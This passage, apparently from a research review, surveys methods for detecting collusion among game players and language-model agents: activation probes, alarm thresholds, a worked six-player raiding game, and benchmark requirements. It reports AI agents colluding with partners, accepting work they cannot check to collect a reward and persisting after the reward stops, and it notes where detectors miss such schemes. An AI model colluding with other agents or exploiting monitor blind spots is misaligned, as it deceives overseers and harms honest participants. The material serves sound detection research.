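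The guarantee failed because the new games did not resemble the old ones. New wordings raised the scores of honest agents with private instructions. One likely reason is that the probe had learned to give low scores to the honest wordings in its training data.

Their repair was to set the threshold on games with a wording left out of training. This worked because those games had the same upward shift as the test games. It also came close to a target false-alarm rate of 5%, with an actual rate of 5.6%.

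This repair works for new wordings of the same task but not for a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe and its threshold from committees to code review, the AUROC was 0.994, but the false-alarm rate was 2.5% instead of 1%. In the other direction, the AUROC was 0.966 and the false-alarm rate was 4.0%. In the committee experiment with a goal trained into the weights, the same kind of threshold flagged 28% of the discussions in which every agent was an unmodified model.

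Mohsin and Rahman recommend setting a new threshold on honest games from the new task, which requires no examples of collusion. But the operator has to be confident that the games are honest. If 1% of them secretly involve collusion and have the highest scores, a threshold set to flag the top 1% will be about as high as the colluders' scores and will miss many similar colluders.

Choosing a new threshold can't fix a detector that gives a few honest games very high scores. Suppose 5 of 100 honest games score above every collusive game, and the other 95 score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.95, but an operator who accepts only one false alarm among the 100 catches no collusion.

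Something similar happened on NARCBench's six task types. With Llama-3.1-70B, Deception Split had an average AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Mohsin and Rahman pooled the task types, the best method for each model caught 17–23%. Each model had at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of nearly 3%. These figures are therefore the share of collusion caught with no false alarms, and they could change a lot with more data. On blackjack, by contrast, Activation Alignment caught every collusive session with Llama-3.1-70B.

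### How different are these games?

Most of these tests changed the subject of a game much more than its structure:

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and Okinawa | Price announcements, firms and country | Sealed bids for public contracts, with the lowest valid bid winning |
| Committee and code review | Subject, vocabulary and evidence | Four rounds of discussion, then a choice between two options |
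| Committee to the six task types | Subject and the way agents interact | Four agents, two of them with secret instructions and a private channel |
| Committee to blackjack | Rules, bets and hidden signals | Four agents, two of them with secret instructions and a private channel |
| Committee to checking each other's work | Number of agents, task and source of the collusion | The model that plays the agents |

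Blackjack is the furthest from the original task, and the only one of the agents' tasks with the fixed rules and payoffs of an ordinary game. But the players bet against the dealer, so when two of them collude, the casino loses rather than the honest agents at the table. The test therefore doesn't show whether a probe would detect two poker players who collude against a third.

Some studies have varied the number of players. Besides the test with eight agents, Mohsin and Rahman used committees of three to eight, but they trained their probe on a mixture of these sizes, so none was new to it. Mazrooei and colleagues varied the skill and habits of their poker agents but kept the game fixed.

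No study seems to have tested one detector while varying the rules, the payoffs and the number of players one at a time, so researchers can only guess why a detector fails in a new game. Okinawa's price limit and announcements are a good explanation for why detectors lost accuracy between Switzerland and Okinawa. Centring the statistics restored the accuracy, but it would also have corrected any other steady difference between the two countries.

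## What would a general detector need?

A general detector would have to work in a game its designers had never seen. Earlier failures suggest seven requirements, and researchers have met some of them much better than others.

### The requirements

A general detector needs a definition of collusion that does not mention the rules of any particular game. A rule about players who rarely shoot each other, for example, cannot be applied to poker. The payoff definition of Foxabbott and colleagues uses only players, policies and expected rewards, and Zeng and Rudzicz applied it to two very different games, Liar's Bar and Cleanup. In Cleanup, four agents collect apples, which stop growing if the river gets too polluted, so somebody has to spend time cleaning it. Agents can also freeze their neighbours temporarily, and allies can agree to freeze only outsiders. The same two inequalities define collusion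 in both games. The definition largely meets this requirement where payoffs are known, but it leaves the choice of baseline open.

A general detector also needs a common record format so that it can run on several games, but no such format is in general use. Mazrooei proposes a simple one that lists the participants, their seats, and the full sequence of moves and chance events. For an unfamiliar game, the record should also include what each player could see at each decision, which other moves were available, and the payoffs. *Colosseum* adds that an auditor should be able to work out easily what would have happened if some of the players had acted differently, without replaying the whole game. Its one-step tasks allow this, but most games don't.

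The honest baseline is harder to get. It can come from self-play, in which programs learn by playing each other, or from past logs. Mazrooei's crude baseline, in which everyone always calls, made honest opponents look like partners, but her self-play baseline worked well in one small poker game. Some games may have no clear honest baseline. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tried to study how long collusion lasts in two market games played by language-model agents. Fresh agents did not compete by default, so Cahyono could not tell lasting collusion from ordinary inertia and dropped both games.

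A general detector must also allow for differences in skill and for information that several players share. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* avoids the problem by requiring identical models in identical roles, which rules out human players. Comparing how each player plays with different groups helps account for skill, but to account for shared information, someone still has to list the public events that honest players would react to.

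Most scores apply only to pairs. Mazrooei defines the detection problem as ranking pairs, which excludes a trio whose members' moves are related only when all three are considered together. Mohsin and Rahman's live monitor handles groups of any size, but it needs a separate suspicion score for each agent. A program can check every group at a table of six, so this requirement is serious only on large platforms.

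Alarm thresholds set on old tasks gave too many false alarms on new ones, so the operator has to reset them for each game, which takes many examples of honest play. With the 1,900 honest discussions that Mohsin and Rahman used, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 19 false alarms. To measure a rate of 0.1%, they expanded the set to 3,894 discussions, and even then the estimate was based on about four false alarms.

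Finally, the tests need hard negatives. The first version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark had no refusers or honest coordinators, and a probe scored an AUROC of 1.00 on it. But the probe gave failed attempts the same scores as successful ones and flagged every "colluder" who had no partner, so it was detecting something other than cooperation. Their later version runs each kind of discussion with the same scenario, group size, names and speaking order, so a detector can't pass by recognising, say, larger committees. No comparable set exists for ordinary games.

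### An unfamiliar six-player game

Suppose a platform launches a game in which Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan, Eve and Finn each own a chest of coins. In each round, all six choose at the same time to raid or guard one other player's chest. A lone raider takes 1 coin, but if several players raid the same chest, each takes 2. A guarded chest loses nothing. In every tenth round, one chest is empty, and the platform secretly tells one of the other players which.

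The operator starts with the log, which lists for each round the six choices, the coins won and lost, and any secret tip. The log also covers other sessions in which these players met different opponents.

The detector also needs a baseline. Suppose everyone raids a random chest. Four other players could join Ann's raid, each with probability 1/5, so she raids alone with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. She therefore takes 2 − 0.41 = 1.59 coins a round on average and loses the same amount to raids on her own chest. Nobody can do better by changing only their own play, so programs could learn this strategy in self-play. But they could also learn to gang up on Finn every round, because joint raids pay more. The operator has to check past logs to see which of these strategies the real players use.

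Ann and Ben have secretly agreed on a list of targets, and in each round they raid the same outsider. Each always takes 2 coins. Neither raids the other, so each loses only 1.19 on average. If the outsiders play at random, each colluder gains 0.81 coins a round and each outsider loses 0.40.

The operator then scores all 56 groups of two to five players. Ann and Ben's moves have a Total Impact of 1.62 coins a round, and adding Cara to the group would lower this to 1.21. After 200 rounds the pair is about 324 coins ahead, while an honest pair's joint result would have a standard deviation of about 36 coins. The mutual information between Ann and Ben's targets is 2 bits, compared with about 0.06 bits by chance for an honest pair.

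The operator can set the threshold for mutual information with a permutation test. This test would work badly for a simple truce, because shuffling the order of Ann's choices doesn't change that she never raids Ben. To detect a truce, the operator needs honest sessions of the same game for comparison.

Other schemes would leave different evidence:

| Scheme | Gain per round | What would catch it | What would miss it |
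|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben never raid each other but choose targets separately | 0.43 each | Total Impact, counts of raids on each other | Mutual information, regret |
| They raid the same outsider every round | 0.81 each | Total Impact, mutual information, counts of raids | Regret |
| They do the same, but raid each other in a fifth of rounds as a disguise | 0.33 each | Total Impact, mutual information | Counts of raids, regret |
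| Dan guards Eve's chest every round | −1.59 for Dan, +1.51 for Eve | Dan's regret, his effect on Eve | Total Impact, mutual information |
| Ann and Ben share their secret tips | Under 0.01 each | Moves that only the partner's tip explains | All the other signals |

Dan's scheme makes sense only if Eve pays him outside the game. Their Total Impact is slightly negative because the pair loses a little more from his missed raids than it saves through his guarding. An operator who used only that score would miss them.

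Shared tips are the slowest to detect. In 200 rounds, Ann or Ben will learn that an outsider's chest is empty about five times. An honest partner would have about a one-in-three chance of avoiding the empty chest all five times. The operator would need around 800 rounds to bring this probability below 1%. But the scheme earns so little that missing it does hardly any harm.

Honest players can also appear to collude. Suppose Cara and Finn both check the public leaderboard and raid the leader because they expect others to do so. Their targets will match more often than they would by chance. The operator should therefore measure dependence separately for each state of the leaderboard, and check whether Cara matches Finn more often than she matches other players who follow the same strategy.

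The detector outputs a short list of suspects with reasons. For Ann and Ben, the reasons would be that they raided the same chest in all 200 rounds, never raided each other and won about 324 coins between them. Before acting, the operator should check new sessions, including some in which the two play apart.

### Comparing players together and apart

If Ann and Ben collude, their play should change when they are at different tables. Comparing their play together and apart removes much of the effect of skill, because a skilled player stays skilled whoever else is at the table. Marginal Impact instead compares how a player treats a partner with how he treats others at the same table.

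It matters what the operator compares. The obvious choice is the pair's winnings, and the figures that Mazrooei gives for all 91 pairs of her poker agents make it possible to try this. The table shows each pair's combined winnings when its members shared a table and when they did not, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Pair | Together | Apart | Change | Change for honest agents of the same strength |
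|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | +86 | +70 | +16 | −30 |
| Weak colluders | +24 | −32 | +56 | +18 |
| Accidental, strong and weak, both helping right | −29 | −69 | +40 | −6 |
| Accidental, both strong, one helping left and one right | +17 | −12 | +29 | −30 |

Strong honest agents win less when they play together because each takes a seat that a weaker opponent might have filled. Compared with honest pairs, both colluding pairs clearly gain from playing together, but the accidental helpers gain at least as much as the strong colluders. The helpers give chips away at every table, and when they sit together, some of those chips stay within the pair. Winnings alone therefore can't distinguish deliberate collusion from a habit of giving chips away.

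A better comparison is between how a player's moves affect the suspected partner and how they affect other people in the same seat. An accidental helper who favours the player on his right does so whoever sits there. Mazrooei's deliberate colluders play honestly with everyone else, so their help should disappear when the partner leaves. Nobody seems to have tested this version of the control.

The operator can also intervene instead of waiting for the right games to occur, most simply by reshuffling the seats. Moving Ben from Ann's right to her left shows whether she helps Ben himself or whoever sits on her right. The operator can also assign tables at random, so that suspects can't choose when to play together. Otherwise, if Ann and Ben usually meet on Saturday nights, when many beginners are online, their good results together may be due to weak opponents rather than collusion.

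With AI agents, the operator can also save a game, replace one player with a fresh copy and continue from the same point. Cahyono did this in the game described earlier, in which two agents must accept or reject work they cannot properly check. An agent that follows the rules always rejects, but a reward for correct verdicts makes accepting profitable. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

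Cahyono let pairs play until they had colluded twice, stopped the reward without telling them, and either kept both agents or replaced one. There were 15 saved games for each of three language models:

| After the reward stopped | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluder accepts, old partner present | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Colluder accepts, partner replaced | 73% | 99% | 56% |
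| Newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both accept, old partner present | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accept, partner replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The together-and-apart control has a serious weakness. The DeepSeek colluder behaved almost exactly the same without its partner, so an investigator who looked only at its moves could mistake it for an accidental helper. Telling the GPT-6-Luna colluder that it had a new partner made no difference. Joint acceptance gave a much clearer result because it also depended on the newcomer, which followed the rule.

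That advantage shrank when the reward continued, with both agents accepting in 33%, 79% and 49% of episodes after the replacement for the models in the same order. The newcomers had started to accept too, so a later comparison could implicate agents that had taken no part in the original collusion. In 69 of 90 runs, collusion formed again within five episodes even though the newcomer was a different model.

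The study used pairs of agents, so there was no outsider and no choice of whom to favour. Cahyono's interpretation is that the colluder had learned to accept a summary as sufficient evidence, whoever sent it. In a three-player game, secretly helping Ben against Cara may depend much more on Ben being there. According to Cahyono, earlier work found that simpler pricing programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. The control should work better for those programs.

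For AI agents, one remedy is to compare the suspects with copies that have no memory of earlier games. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion in all 45 saved games. Cahyono deleted only one of the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts at a time, and collusion continued in eight of the nine cases (three deletions in each of three models). If the suspects are people, an operator can only look for games they played before they met.

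### The missing benchmark

No existing test set covers all the requirements, but several contain useful parts. Rose and colleagues come closest on unseen tasks, and Mohsin and Rahman on honest lookalikes:

| Test set | Games or tasks | Players | Honest lookalikes | Detector tested on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazrooei | One small poker game | 3 | Accidental helpers | No |
| Rose and colleagues | Committees, six other task types, blackjack | Mostly 4 | None with secret instructions | Yes |
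| Mohsin and Rahman | Committees and code review | 3 to 8 | Refusers, honest coordinators, open preferences | Yes, between the two tasks |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Liar's Bar and Cleanup | 4 | Tools offered fairly to everyone | No detector tested |

A benchmark for general detectors would need many games with different rules, including games with and without hidden information, simultaneous moves and zero-sum payoffs. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) describes a software library that could host it. The library supports all these kinds of games, with different numbers of players, and includes learning algorithms that could produce honest baselines. Someone would still have to create the colluders and the lookalikes.

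Each game should come in versions that differ in one feature at a time, such as the number of players or the payoffs. The colluding groups should range from two players to all but one, with separate results for each group size.

The strength of collusion should vary too, to show whether a detector catches only the strongest collusion. Mazrooei controlled it through the weight that each colluder gave to its partner's winnings. In her poker game, a weight of 0.3 earned the pair only 4 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while 0.5 earned about 10 thousandths and 0.9 about 59. *Colosseum* describes a similar scale for teams, on which an agent can move gradually from the team's goal to the colluding group's hidden goal.

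Colluders should also come from several sources, not only algorithms that maximise joint winnings. Zeng and Rudzicz, for example, offered one language-model agent a secret message channel or secret strategic advice, and described it as unfair to the others. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, who could also refuse. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. In Liar's Bar, the offer came at game 20 of 50, so the record also includes the same agents' play before they had the tool.

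The honest players should include beginners, accidental helpers and players who attack the leader. Open alliances need separate labels. Two players who publicly agree to a truce may meet the payoff definition of collusion, but whether a detector should flag them depends on the game's rules. A benchmark could score detectors on finding every group that meets the definition, and separately on picking out the groups that the rules forbid.

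Some games should stay secret until the final test so that developers can't tune their detectors to them. These games would also need a clear honest default, since Cahyono's market experiments failed without one. For each game, developers could receive the rules and a set of honest logs but no examples of collusion, which is roughly what the operator of a new game would have.

Mohsin and Rahman turn the pitfalls they found into a checklist for monitors of AI agents, and much of it would apply to such a benchmark. For example, the benchmark is too easy if a simple classifier that uses only superficial features does nearly as well as the detector.

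### One detector or a shared procedure?

The best argument that a general detector is feasible is that colluders can win more within a game only through moves that affect the payoffs. If the rules are exact and the payoffs are known, self-play can supply a baseline without an expert's description of collusion. The search through groups also doesn't depend on the game. In the raiding game, the operator found Ann and Ben without any past examples of collusion.

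However, the operator in that example also needed knowledge that the formulas did not provide. The operator had to know that honest players might follow the leaderboard, and had to find out whether they normally raid at random or gang up on one player. Self-play cannot show which they do, because both ways of playing are stable. Also, if colluders are paid outside the game, as Dan was, their joint winnings may not rise.

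Using several signals together would catch more schemes, but five signals applied to 56 groups make 280 tests per table, so the operator would have to set stricter thresholds or collect more data.

A shared procedure with game-specific parts is the more realistic goal for now. The record format, the search through groups, the method for setting thresholds, the together-and-apart control and the tests with lookalikes could be the same for every game. People who know the game would supply the value function, the list of public events that honest players react to, and the rules on alliances. These parts would be short and simple for the raiding game, but the value function alone would be a large project for a battle royale. The operator of a battle royale might do better to keep using landing spots and final ranks and take the rest of the procedure from the shared version.
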